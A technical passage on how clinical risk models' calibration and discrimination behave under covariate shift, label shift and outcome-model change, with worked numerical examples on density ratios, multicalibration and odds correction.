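Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, describe all the models that are calibrated at each predicted risk. Any such model divides people into groups and gives everyone in a group that group's outcome rate. With a single group, the model predicts the overall outcome rate for everybody. With groups as fine as the covariates allow, it predicts p(x), which is the case the theorem covers.

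### What overlap means

If the covariates have only a few possible values, the overlap condition means that every kind of patient in the target must also occur in the source. A continuous covariate such as blood pressure takes any exact value with probability zero, so the condition has to be defined for sets of values. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls this condition absolute continuity: any set with probability zero in the source has probability zero in the target or, equivalently, any set with positive probability in the target has positive probability in the source. He considers this a rather strong assumption. Steingrimsson and colleagues call it positivity, the name medical statisticians use, and explain it informally as meaning that every covariate pattern in the target can turn up in the source data if the sample is large enough.

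Many papers describe the condition as containment of supports, and so does van Amsterdam's theorem. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define the support of a distribution as the set of points whose every neighborhood has positive probability. Absolute continuity implies that the source's support contains the target's, because otherwise some point of the target's support would have a neighborhood with probability zero in the source and positive probability in the target.

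The converse is false. Suppose the covariate is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 in the source, and everyone in the target has the value 0.5. The target's support is the single point 0.5, which lies inside the source's support, but the source gives that point probability zero. A model could equal p(x) everywhere except at 0.5, where it predicts 0.9 and the true risk is 0.2. Its mean pointwise error would be 0 in the source and 0.7 in the target. A clinic that gives everyone the same dose of a drug is a target of this kind if the covariate is the dose and the source patients' doses varied continuously with their weight.

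This counterexample depends on a model or a true risk that jumps at one value. If f and p are both continuous and differ at 0.5, they also differ on a small interval around 0.5. That interval has positive probability in the source, so the source error can't be zero. When f and p are continuous, it is therefore enough that the source's support contains the target's. A logistic regression with continuous terms is continuous. The theorem needs the stronger condition because it makes no assumption about the shape of either function.

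A more practical difficulty is that patients who are rare in the source population may be missing from the training sample. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) points out that an event may be so much more probable in the target than in the source that in practice it seems impossible in the source. If one source patient in 10,000 has a rare condition, a training sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including nobody with it. The populations overlap, so the theorem still applies, but a model trained on such a sample has no data on these patients' risk, and f(x) = p(x) holds for them only if the model's form happens to extrapolate well.

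### Patients the source never had

Suppose that nobody in the source was older than 80, that 10% of target patients are, and that the model is exactly right up to age 80 and wrong by 0.15 on average after that. The mean pointwise error in the target is

0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015.

A model whose ICI looks excellent, such as the best of the heart-attack models with 0.013, can still underestimate a patient's risk enough to change their treatment. For example, if doctors treat patients with a risk of at least 20%, an 85-year-old with a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 25% goes untreated.

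The older patients' predicted risks determine whether the calibration plot shows the problem. If their predicted risks are higher than everyone else's, the curve is off by about 0.15 at its upper end, and Emax is at least that large. But suppose there are nine younger patients for each older one at every predicted risk, and the older patient's true risk is always 0.15 higher than predicted. Then the whole curve lies 0.015 above the diagonal, and Emax is 0.015. No summary of that curve can recover the 0.15 error, so the analyst has to draw a separate curve for patients over 80.

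Austin and Steyerberg argue that poor calibration in a sparsely populated range of predicted risk should not disqualify a model that is excellent for the large majority. This argument is sensible for choosing between two models, but weaker when doctors can identify the people in the sparse range in advance. A hospital could, for example, use the model up to age 80 and another method after that.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, split their bound on a classifier's target error into a part from reweighted source errors and a part from the region where the source has no patients. They see hardly any way to estimate the second part without extra assumptions, so they replace it with its worst case, which can't exceed the share of target patients in that region. For the patients over 80, the worst case adds 0.10 to the mean pointwise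 error, compared with 0.015 in the example.

A better figure can't be estimated from the source population because that population doesn't determine the risk of people it doesn't contain. Chen and Xia prove that a conditional probability such as p(x) is arbitrary outside the support of the population that defines it. If nobody in the source is older than 80, any risk for 85-year-olds is consistent with the source data. So calling a shift toward older patients a covariate shift assumes something about the target that no amount of source data could confirm or refute.

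Overlap is easier to check because doing so requires only covariates. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, which is about treatment effects, recommends estimating each person's probability of belonging to the trial given their covariates and plotting the distribution of these scores. People with scores near zero have few or no counterparts in the trial. If the trial's eligibility rules excluded some of them, the paper advises researchers to narrow the target population rather than extrapolate too far. The same advice applies to a risk model trained on trial participants.

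### A model that is nearly right

Developers can't expect a real model to be strongly calibrated, and when the covariates are continuous, they couldn't confirm it even if one were. Gupta and colleagues cite a proof by Barber that if a method gives valid confidence intervals for p(x) in every population, those intervals can't shrink to zero width, however large the sample. Developers therefore need to know how a small error in the source population changes in the target population.

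The density ratio w(x) is how many times more common covariate value x is in the target than in the source. If the target is absolutely continuous with respect to the source, and p(x) is the same in both, then

E_T[e(X)] = E_S[w(X) · e(X)].

With a finite number of kinds of patient, this is just multiplying and dividing by the source share: P_T(x) · e(x) = P_S(x) · [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] · e(x), added up over all x. The same identity holds for any loss, and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses it in that general form. If W is the largest value of w(x), it follows that

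E_T[e(X)] ≤ W · E_S[e(X)].

When the source error is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the bound agrees with the theorem. When the source error is small but not zero, the target error can be much larger. Suppose the model is wrong by 0.40 for a small group of patients and exactly right for everyone else:

| Patients | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
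| Badly predicted group | 5% | 40% | 8 | 0.40 |
| Everyone else | 95% | 60% | 0.63 | 0 |

The mean pointwise error is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 in the source and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 in the target. The bound is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, so the target error is the largest the bound allows. If the model underestimates the risk of everyone in the group, the ICI also rises from 0.02 to 0.16, even though no prediction has become worse and no patient's risk has changed.

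The bound is exact here because all the error falls on the patients whose share grows most. If the error were 0.02 for every patient, it would be 0.02 in the target too, far below the bound of 0.16. If the small group were predicted perfectly and the others had an error of about 0.021 each, the error would fall from 0.02 to 0.013. The general rule follows from the fact that w(x) always averages 1 over the source:

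E_T[e(X)] − E_S[e(X)] = Cov_S( w(X), e(X) ).

The error grows if the model tends to be worse for the patients who become more common, and shrinks if it tends to be better for them. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a covariate associated with the size of the prediction error a prediction error modifier. In one of their examples, the squared error and the chance of belonging to the target both rise with the covariate, and the mean squared error is 0.47 in the source and 0.74 in the target.

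In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), the covariate x runs from −1 to 1, the true risk is 1/(1+e^(−x)), and the model predicts 1/(1+e^(−5x)), which makes the effect of x five times too strong. The model is right at x = 0 and off by about 0.30 at x = 0.5. The covariate follows a truncated normal distribution with a scale of 0.25, and the researchers move its center while the true risk at each x stays fixed. The formulas give a mean absolute difference between predicted and true risk of about 0.16 with the center at 0 and about 0.26 with the center at 0.5. The ICI equals this mean difference because each prediction corresponds to a single value of x, so no errors cancel.

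The researchers want a calibration measure to stay constant in this situation, and they propose one that depends less on the covariate distribution. Like the standardized ICI, such a measure doesn't show how far off the predictions are for a hospital's own patients, which is what the rise from 0.16 to 0.26 reflects.

The bound is useful only if W is finite and not too large. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that W is finite, as most work on reweighting does. They also relate the density ratio to the scores in the overlap check. In an equal mix of the two populations, the probability that a person with covariates x comes from the source is 1/(1+w(x)), so a density ratio of 8 corresponds to a score of 1/9, or about 0.11. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) applies the limit to groups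 instead of single points, requiring that no group be more than W times as common in the target as in the source.

The density ratio w(x) can be unbounded even if the two populations have the same support. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) gives the example of a uniform target and a source whose density falls to zero at one point. If the source density is 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, then w(x) = 1/(2x). A model that is wrong by 0.5 below x = 0.1 and right elsewhere has an average error of 0.005 in the source and 0.05 in the target, ten times as much. If the model is wrong only below x = 0.01, the error is 0.00005 in the source and 0.005 in the target, a hundred times as much. The target error still shrinks as the source error does, but it can exceed any fixed multiple of the source error.

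A cruder bound works in such cases. Choose any cutoff K and separate the target patients with a density ratio of at most K from the others. The first group contributes at most K times the source error, and each of the others has an error of at most 1, so

E_T[e(X)] ≤ K · E_S[e(X)] + P_T( w(X) > K ).

In the example with the density 2x, 10% of target patients have a ratio above 5, so a source error of 0.005 guarantees a target error of at most 5 × 0.005 + 0.10 = 0.125. The actual target error was 0.05. The bound also covers patients who are absent from the source, if we count their ratio as infinite. If 10% of target patients are over 80, the source has nobody that old, and the ratio for everyone else is at most 3, then a source error of 0.01 guarantees a target error of at most 3 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.13. The missing patients account for 0.10 of that bound, and a larger training sample from the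 same source wouldn't reduce their share.

In both bounds, the source error has to be the mean pointwise error, which a developer can't compute without knowing p(x). The ICI can't replace it, so a low ICI in the source doesn't limit the error in the target.

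## Why calibration at each predicted risk may not carry over

Van Amsterdam uses "perfectly calibrated" in two senses. His formal definition is moderate calibration (the model is right on average at each predicted risk), but his theorem assumes strong calibration (the model is right at every covariate value). In practice, validation studies can test only moderate calibration, so a good calibration plot doesn't establish what the theorem assumes.

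Van Amsterdam's simulation doesn't show the difference between calibration at each predicted risk and calibration at each covariate value, because its prognostic model has only one covariate and each predicted risk corresponds to a single value of that covariate. He acknowledges that if a model's miscalibration depends on the covariates, its average calibration will generally change with the case-mix. But a model whose calibration curve lies exactly on the diagonal can also have errors that depend on the covariates.

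### Two groups and one prediction

The constant model from the first section, which predicts 0.2 for everybody, shows how this happens. Suppose a target population contains the same two risk groups as the source, but in different proportions:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a true risk of 0.1 | 50% | 20% |
| Share with a true risk of 0.3 | 50% | 80% |
| Outcomes per 1,000 people | 50 + 150 = 200 | 20 + 240 = 260 |
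| Predicted risk | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ICI | 0 | 0.06 |
| Mean pointwise error | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This is a pure covariate shift, since neither group's risk has changed. Overlap is complete, and the density ratio is only 0.4 for the low-risk group and 1.6 for the high-risk group. The ICI nevertheless rises from 0 to 0.06 because the two groups' errors, which cancelled in the source, no longer cancel in the target. The mean pointwise error stays at 0.10 because the model's error for each person is unchanged.

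The guarantee about net benefit no longer holds either. Suppose doctors treat people with a risk of at least 25%, so that one needless treatment counts a third as much as one needed treatment. The model still leads them to treat nobody, which has a net benefit of 0. Treating everybody would do slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.26 − 0.74/3 = 0.013. In the source, treating everybody would have had a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80/3 = −0.067, so following the model was better.

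Van Amsterdam advises that a marked change in a prognostic model's calibration may warrant further research, whereas a change in discrimination is to be expected. The advice is sensible, but the research may show that only the mix of patients has changed.

### The covariance rule

A short calculation gives the size of the change for any model. Suppose the model is calibrated at each predicted risk in the source, the shift is a covariate shift, and the target is absolutely continuous with respect to the source. We can write the outcome rate among target people with a predicted risk of s as an average of true risks over source people, weighted by the density ratio:

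c_T(s) = E_T[ p(X) | f(X)=s ] = E_S[ w(X) p(X) | f(X)=s ] / E_S[ w(X) | f(X)=s ].

The denominator is the number of times more common a predicted risk of s is in the target than in the source. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and calibration in the source means that E_S[p(X) | f(X)=s] = s. Therefore

c_T(s) = s + Cov_S( w(X), p(X) | f(X)=s ) / E_S[ w(X) | f(X)=s ].

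For the constant model, w averages 1, p averages 0.2, and their product averages (0.4 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.3)/2 = 0.26. The covariance is 0.06, and the outcome rate in the target is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, as in the table. In general, the curve rises above the diagonal if, among people with the same prediction, those at higher risk become more common.

To get the ICI in the target, we average the absolute gaps over the target's predicted risks. This cancels the denominator and leaves

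ICI_T = E_S[ |Cov_S( w(X), p(X) | f(X) )| ].

The covariance of w and p is never larger than the product of their standard deviations, so the calibration error is limited by how much w and p each vary among people with the same prediction. In the example the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.1, so the largest possible covariance is exactly 0.06.

Whatever w is, c_T(s) lies between the lowest and highest true risk among people with a predicted risk of s, because it is an average of their true risks. If everyone with a prediction of 0.20 has a true risk between 0.18 and 0.22, covariate shift with full overlap can't push the observed rate outside that range. The constant model gives the same prediction to people with true risks of 0.1 and 0.3, so its observed rate can end up anywhere between those values.

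The rule also applies to models that rank people well, such as Van Calster and colleagues' simulated model, in which the errors from too-large and too-small coefficients cancelled out. At any predicted risk, the model overestimates risk for people whose prediction comes mainly from overweighted predictors and underestimates it for those whose prediction comes mainly from underweighted ones. In a clinic with more underestimated patients at each predicted risk, the calibration curve would lie above the diagonal.

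### When the covariance is zero

A source-calibrated model stays calibrated exactly when the covariance is zero at every predicted risk that occurs in the target. This can happen in several ways:

- The model is right at every covariate value. Everyone with a prediction of s then has a true risk of s, so p doesn't vary and can't covary with anything. This is the case that van Amsterdam's theorem covers.
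- The shift depends only on the predicted risk. Suppose a clinic accepts every patient with a predicted risk above 10% and nobody else. The density ratio is then the same for everyone with the same prediction, and the curve above 10% doesn't move. If the clinic also gives priority to diabetics, and diabetes is one of the covariates, the density ratio varies among people with the same prediction and this protection is gone.
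- The shift is unrelated to the risk differences that the model pools. Suppose half of each risk group in the constant-model example is female, and the target has 80% women but is otherwise like the source. The two risk groups still make up half the population each, so the outcome rate stays at 0.20.

The covariance can also be zero because changes offset each other. Suppose the constant model predicts 0.2 for three equally large groups with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and in the target the lowest- and highest-risk groups grow to 45% each while the middle group shrinks to 10%. The average risk is still 0.2, so the ICI is still 0, but the mean pointwise error rises from 0.067 to 0.09. The ICI can therefore stay the same while the predictions become less accurate for the average patient.

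Only the first case guarantees calibration under every covariate shift with overlap. In the others, calibration depends on the target, so one successful external validation doesn't show that the model will be calibrated at the next hospital.

### The expectation consistency theorem

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state a closely related condition for classifiers with any number of classes. For a yes-or-no outcome, their theorem says that under covariate shift the outcome rate at a predicted risk of s is the same in source and target if and only if

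E_S[ p(X) | f(X)=s ] = E_T[ p(X) | f(X)=s ].

The theorem follows from the law of total expectation, by which each side of the equation equals the outcome rate in its population. If the model is calibrated in the source, the condition is equivalent to a covariance of zero. Dong and colleagues emphasize that this condition is much weaker than requiring the two covariate distributions to match, as reweighting methods try to make them do.

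Their example has one covariate, x, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The model predicts 1 − 0.25x², and the true risk is 1 − 0.5|x|. Both formulas give negative values when x is below −2 or above 2, which is true of about 7% of each population, so the example makes sense only between those values. People at x = −1 and x = 1 get the same prediction, 0.75. Of the people with that prediction, 73% are at −1 in the source and 73% are at 1 in the target. The true risk is 0.5 at both points, so the observed rate for that prediction is 0.5 in both populations.

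The theorem therefore implies that the observed rates stay the same after the shift, so the model is calibrated afterward only if it was calibrated before. Here the model is off by 0.25 for everyone with a prediction of 0.75, both before and after the shift. The distribution of predicted risks doesn't change either, so the ICI has the same nonzero value in both populations.

The example works because the true risk is symmetric around zero. If the risk were 0.4 at x = −1 and 0.6 at x = 1, the observed rate at a prediction of 0.75 would be 0.45 in the source and 0.55 in the target.

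Dong and colleagues also report errors for image classifiers that had been calibrated on the source. For classifiers of handwritten and street-number digits, the expected calibration error was 1.5% on the source and 16.2% on a different set of handwritten digits. For a classifier of 1,000 kinds of object, it was 1.5% on the source images and 55.8% on sketches. Calibration on the source therefore isn't enough, but these results are weak evidence for the covariance mechanism in particular. The source contains few images that look like sketches, so a lack of overlap probably explains much of the second result.

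The condition is hard to apply in practice mainly because it involves p(x), which nobody observes. Dong and colleagues estimate p(x) with an additional classifier and build a training method on it, one of several methods for target populations without outcome data.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a requirement between moderate and strong calibration. Computer scientists introduced it in 2018 as a fairness criterion, to keep a model from being systematically wrong about particular groups. One chooses a class H of functions h(x) and requires that, for every h in H and every predicted risk s,

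E_S[ h(X) (Y − f(X)) | f(X)=s ] = 0.

If h is 1 for everybody, this is moderate calibration. If h is 1 for people over 80 and 0 for everyone else, it is moderate calibration among people over 80. For other nonnegative functions, it is moderate calibration after weighting each person by h(x). If H contains every function of the covariates, the model must have f(x) = p(x), which is strong calibration. The larger H is, the closer the requirement is to strong calibration.

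Under covariate shift, weighting source people by the density ratio w makes their distribution match the target population's. So if w is in H, the condition for h = w means that the model is calibrated at each predicted risk in the target. The constant model fails this condition because the average of w(X)(Y − 0.2) is 0.06, which is the gap in the target.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used this idea to estimate the average outcome in a target population without having to specify that population when building the model. Their main theorem needs only multiaccuracy, a weaker property that drops the condition on the predicted risk and requires that E[h(X)(Y − f(X))] be close to zero. If the target's density ratio is in the class, multiaccuracy makes the average prediction match the outcome rate, but the calibration curve can still be too high at some predicted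 risks and too low at others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, also credit Kim and colleagues with the stronger result that a multicalibrated model stays calibrated in the target whenever the class includes the density ratio.

Kim and colleagues tested the approach on two American household surveys linked to death certificates. The source survey, NHANES, had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years. The target survey, NHIS, had 19,738 adults and a lower mortality of 17.6%, partly because its share of people aged 75 or over was half as large. A random forest trained on the source misestimated average mortality in the target by 1.1 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted the model to be multicalibrated, using only source data, the error was 0.5 points.

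The correction reduced the error in 11 of 12 demographic subgroups. Among people aged 18 to 24, whose mortality was only 2.2%, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8. It rose only among people aged 75 or over, from 0.5 points to 2.2. These are errors in average risk, so they measure mean calibration within subgroups, not calibration across the whole curve.

Wu and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, about accuracy. An approximately multicalibrated model has nearly the lowest possible mean squared error in every target if the class is rich enough to detect any remaining pattern in the outcomes and still contains its functions after they are multiplied by the possible density ratios. Using a class that rich effectively demands strong calibration again. The multicalibration error must also be impractically small. For a model with ten distinct predictions, a guarantee of coming within 0.03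 of the best possible mean squared error requires a squared multicalibration error below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### What multicalibration costs

The first drawback of requiring calibration within groups is that it can take more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares how many observations a learner needs to reach an error of ε. Without groups, about 1/ε² are enough, because the learner can estimate the overall outcome rate and predict it for everyone. With a fixed list of groups, the number still grows as 1/ε², because the learner can predict the outcome rate in each combination of group memberships (up to 32 combinations for five yes-or-no characteristics). If the list can grow as ε shrinks, about 1/ε³ observations are necessary in the worst case, and also sufficient up to logarithmic factors.

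The error in these results is the group-weighted version of the expected calibration error. With the density ratio as the weight, it equals the target's ICI for a model with a finite number of distinct predictions. The theory uses weights of at most 1, however, and a density ratio can be as large as W. The learner therefore needs an error of ε/W in the source to guarantee an ICI of ε in the target. For a target ICI of 0.02, this gives the following orders of magnitude, without constants, logarithmic factors or the number of combinations:

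| Largest density ratio W | Source error needed | Observations, fixed list of groups | Observations, growing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 8 | 0.0025 | 160,000 | 64 million |

ADNEX was developed on data from 5,909 patients. The worst case may be pessimistic for medical data, but the hard instance behind it is ordinary, with a single covariate and a risk that rises steadily along it.

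Richer classes require more observations. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, considers classes too large to list, such as all small decision trees over the patients' characteristics. He measures their richness by the VC dimension d, the largest number of people that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. His practical algorithm needs about d/ε³ observations, while about 1/ε³ + d/ε² would be enough for a learner with unlimited computing power.

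Okoroafor also shows that checking whether an existing model is multicalibrated can be harder than building a multicalibrated one. For some classes, even approximating a given model's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Anyone with a model and outcome data can compute the overall ICI in seconds, but verifying multicalibration over a rich class may be infeasible. This problem does not arise with a short list of named groups, because the analyst can draw a calibration curve for each.

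Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy when data are limited. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), using more groups and finer ranges of predicted risk improved calibration but could slightly increase the squared error, especially when the data were split into many small cells. Kim and colleagues write that multicalibration involves no trade-off with accuracy. This holds in a whole population, because the true risk is both perfectly multicalibrated and as accurate as possible.

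### Choosing the class without knowing the target

A developer can't put the density ratio of an unknown hospital into the class, but can include a family of plausible ones. Kim and colleagues assume that the probability that a person with covariates x comes from the source has a certain form, such as a logistic regression on the covariates, and include the density ratios for all possible coefficients. The guarantee then covers every target for which that assumption holds.

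The form of the correction affects how well a model handles shift. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from 31,319 online interviews and created artificial target populations that differed from the interview sample by increasing amounts. They corrected one forest with ridge regression, a form of linear regression with shrunken coefficients, and another with decision trees. The ridge-corrected forest had low errors overall. The tree-corrected forest did well when the shift followed a decision tree, but had considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic regression.

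For developers with data from several places, Wu and colleagues suggest a class of functions made up of ratios and their linear combinations. The ratios, estimated with a classifier, measure how much more or less common each kind of person is in each place than in the pooled data. Including the combinations adds no further requirement, because a model that meets the condition for two functions also meets it for any weighted sum of them. A model that is multicalibrated for the ratios of five hospitals is therefore calibrated in any population that is a blend of the five, but not necessarily in a sixth hospital whose mix of patients no blend can reproduce. They also let the ratios depend on the outcome, which becomes important when the outcome model changes.

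Ye and Li prove that if the class contains only an approximation to the density ratio, the multicalibration error in the target is at most the error in the source plus a term proportional to the distance between the density ratio and the nearest function in the class. They also show which targets a given class covers. For every nonnegative function h in the class, reweighting the source population by h gives a target where the error is at most the source error divided by the average of h. If h picks out a group that makes up 5% of the source, and the target consists entirely of that group, a source error of 0.005 allows a target error of up to 0.10.

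For most clinical models, developers should probably report the ICI separately for the groups whose shares are likely to differ between hospitals, such as age bands or patients with diabetes. If a new hospital differs from the source only in the shares of these groups, its ICI can't exceed the average of the group ICIs, weighted by its own shares. In the two-group example, each group has an ICI of 0.10, so the bound for any mix is 0.10. The overall ICI of 0 doesn't reveal this possible miscalibration. The ICIs of small groups need the bias correction. No set of weights on recorded covariates can protect against a difference in an unrecorded variable.

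## What happens when the link between covariates and outcome changes

Every guarantee so far has assumed that people with the same covariates have the same risk in both populations. When that assumption fails, the true risk needs a subscript: p_S(x) in the source and p_T(x) in the target. Suppose a model is perfect in the source, so that f(x) = p_S(x) for everyone. Its mean pointwise error in the target is then

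E_T|f(X) − p_T(X)| = E_T|p_S(X) − p_T(X)|,

which is the average gap between the two true risks among target patients. Suppose better surgery has cut every patient's risk of death by a third since the developers collected their data. Patients to whom the model gives an average risk of 6% now have an average risk of 4%, so the error is 0.02. A larger source sample wouldn't reduce it, because the model already has the source risk exactly right.

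For an imperfect model, the triangle inequality gives

E_T|f(X) − p_T(X)| ≤ E_T|f(X) − p_S(X)| + E_T|p_S(X) − p_T(X)|.

The first term on the right is the model's error as an estimate of the source risk, averaged over target patients, and the density-ratio bounds apply to it. The second term is the outcome-model change. The mean pointwise error in the target is also at least the absolute difference between the two terms. If they are 0.02 and 0.05, the error lies between 0.03 and 0.07. It would be 0.03 if the model underestimated every risk by 0.02 and every risk then fell by 0.05. The upper limit also holds for the ICI, but the lower limit doesn't, because errors among people with the same prediction can cancel.

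### Label shift and its correction

Under label shift, a single number determines how every risk changes. Write π for the prevalence, the share of people who have the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for a person with covariates x are the prevalence odds, π/(1−π), times the likelihood ratio P(x|Y=1)/P(x|Y=0). Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so

odds_T(x) = r · odds_S(x), where r = [π_T/(1−π_T)] / [π_S/(1−π_S)].

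If the prevalence rises from 20% to 50%, the prevalence odds rise from 1/4 to 1, and r is 4. A model that was perfect in the source is now too low for everyone:

| Predicted risk | Predicted odds | True odds in the target | True risk in the target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The gap between predicted and true risk is largest at a predicted risk of 1/3, where the true risk is 2/3. All the gaps have the same sign, so the ICI equals the difference between the new prevalence and the average predicted risk.

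The remedy is to multiply every predicted odds by r, which in a logistic regression means adding log r to the intercept. This works even for a model that is calibrated only at each predicted risk, although such a model has no comparable guarantee under covariate shift. Label shift doesn't change how the predictions are distributed among people with the outcome or among people without it, so Bayes' rule applies to the prediction just as it does to the covariates. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) proves a version of this for predictions sorted into bins. In its simulated example, the uncorrected probabilities lay well off the diagonal of the calibration plot, and the corrected ones lay almost on it, whether the correction used true or estimated prevalences.

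The correction does not remove errors the model already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the error in the log-odds stays the same size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. Suppose the model predicts 0.10 for patients whose source risk is 0.05. After the correction with r = 4, it predicts 0.31, but their true risk in the target population is 0.17, so the error grows from 0.05 to 0.13.

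The correction also needs the target prevalence, which a disease registry sometimes supplies. Otherwise, analysts can estimate it from the predictions for target patients. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) notes that the classic algorithm for this assumes calibrated source probabilities, which modern neural networks don't provide. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also treats recalibrating over-confident classifiers as a necessary step before estimating the prevalence.

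### Predicting from causes and predicting from effects

Under van Amsterdam's causal definition of case-mix, analysts should expect a covariate shift when a model predicts an effect from its causes and a label shift when it predicts a cause from its effects. The definition rests on the independence of causal mechanisms, a principle from causal theory that how common the causes are does not affect how they produce their effects. For example, two hospitals may treat people of different ages, but a given age should raise the risk of a heart attack equally in both.

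A model that predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol should therefore stay calibrated in a new hospital, if its predicted risks are correct at every covariate value. A model that detects a current heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram loses its calibration, as in the table above, but by van Amsterdam's Theorem 2 it still ranks patients as well as before.

The theorem assumes label shift and a prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 in both populations. At a threshold τ, the model's sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whose predicted risk exceeds τ, and its specificity is the share of people without the outcome whose predicted risk doesn't. Under these assumptions, sensitivity and specificity are the same in source and target at every threshold, and so is the AUC. This is because, for a given model, these quantities depend only on the distribution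 of covariates within each outcome group, which label shift leaves unchanged. The result holds even if the model is miscalibrated or predicts poorly.

| Situation | What differs between populations | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from causes (age, for a future heart attack) | The covariates | Kept, if the model is right at every covariate value | Usually changes |
| Prediction from effects (chest pain, for a current one) | The prevalence | Changes | Kept |
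| Covariate and outcome share a cause (yellow fingers and lung cancer) | The shared cause, smoking | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The population acts directly on the effect | The mechanism itself | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's calibration and discrimination both stay stable across hospitals in a validation study, this proves the hospitals weren't meaningfully different, because a real change in case-mix should have changed one of the two measures. He therefore considers it better evidence of a robust model when one stays stable and the other changes. This is a useful rule of thumb, but not proof. He himself describes covariate shifts in which two changes in the risk distribution offset each other and leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration and AUC can also both stay stable when the true risks change, as a later example shows.

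The other limits van Amsterdam describes matter more in practice. Neither guarantee applies to the many diagnostic models that use both causes and effects as predictors. Systematic reviews of diagnostic studies also find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which contradicts Theorem 2's assumption. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. One likely reason is that disease varies in severity, and referral hospitals see more advanced cases with plainer symptoms. Van Amsterdam adds that a recorded diagnosis may itself be an effect of some underlying process. He suggests using mostly causes as predictors when dependable calibration is needed and mostly effects when dependable ranking is needed, though this can mean giving up informative predictors. His simulation and a reanalysis of published validations fit the pattern, but the reanalysis had no calibration data.

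### A cause that the model leaves out

A model that predicts from causes stays calibrated in a new population only if it includes the causes that differ between the populations. Suppose patients with the same recorded covariates have a risk of 0.1 if they don't smoke and 0.3 if they do, and the model doesn't record smoking. In the source population, 25% of them smoke, so their risk given the recorded covariates is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. In the target population, 60% smoke, and the risk is 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.22. A model that correctly predicted 0.15 in the source population now underestimates the risk by 0.07, although the risks for smokers and non-smokers haven't changed. If the model had included smoking, the same difference would have been a covariate shift that didn't affect calibration.

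When the prevalence differs, analysts commonly apply the odds correction to prognostic models too. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, examine what this assumes about the causes. They consider a yes-or-no marker T, such as a BRCA1 mutation for breast cancer, and two unrecorded causes, U and V. Every case requires U, which could be whatever turns a pre-cancer malignant. V, such as smoking, can lead to the disease without the marker. The outcome occurs if U is present with T, V or both.

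In the numerical example, the three causes, T, U and V, are independent. Their frequencies are 25%, 75% and 50% in the source and 33%, 80% and 67% in the target. The prevalence of the outcome is 47% in the source and 62% in the target. The following table gives the true risks and the risks that three ways of transporting the marker would predict. The last column is the average error over target patients, a third of whom have the marker.

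| | Risk with marker | Risk without marker | Mean pointwise error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk in the target | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Source risks unchanged | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Odds correction for prevalence | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Odds of all three causes raised equally | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Leaving the source risks unchanged is right if U and V are equally common in both populations, so that breast cancer rates differ only because mutation rates do. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call that unrealistic. The odds correction is right if sensitivity and specificity are constant, but they found no simple way for the causes to vary that keeps both constant. Their proposal, in the last row, is for analysts who know only the new prevalence and have no reason to attribute the difference to one cause over another. In this example the odds correction does about as well as their proposal,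 and both are far better than no correction. The odds correction can therefore be a reasonable approximation even where label shift doesn't strictly hold, but a different pattern of causes could reverse the ranking.

### Changed measurement

The true risk at covariates x also changes if x no longer means the same thing. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) studies models whose predictors are measured differently in the validation data. Measurement error alone doesn't spoil calibration. A model built on noisy measurements of body weight is calibrated for patients whose measurements are equally noisy, because it was fitted to the relationship between the noisy measurements and the outcome.

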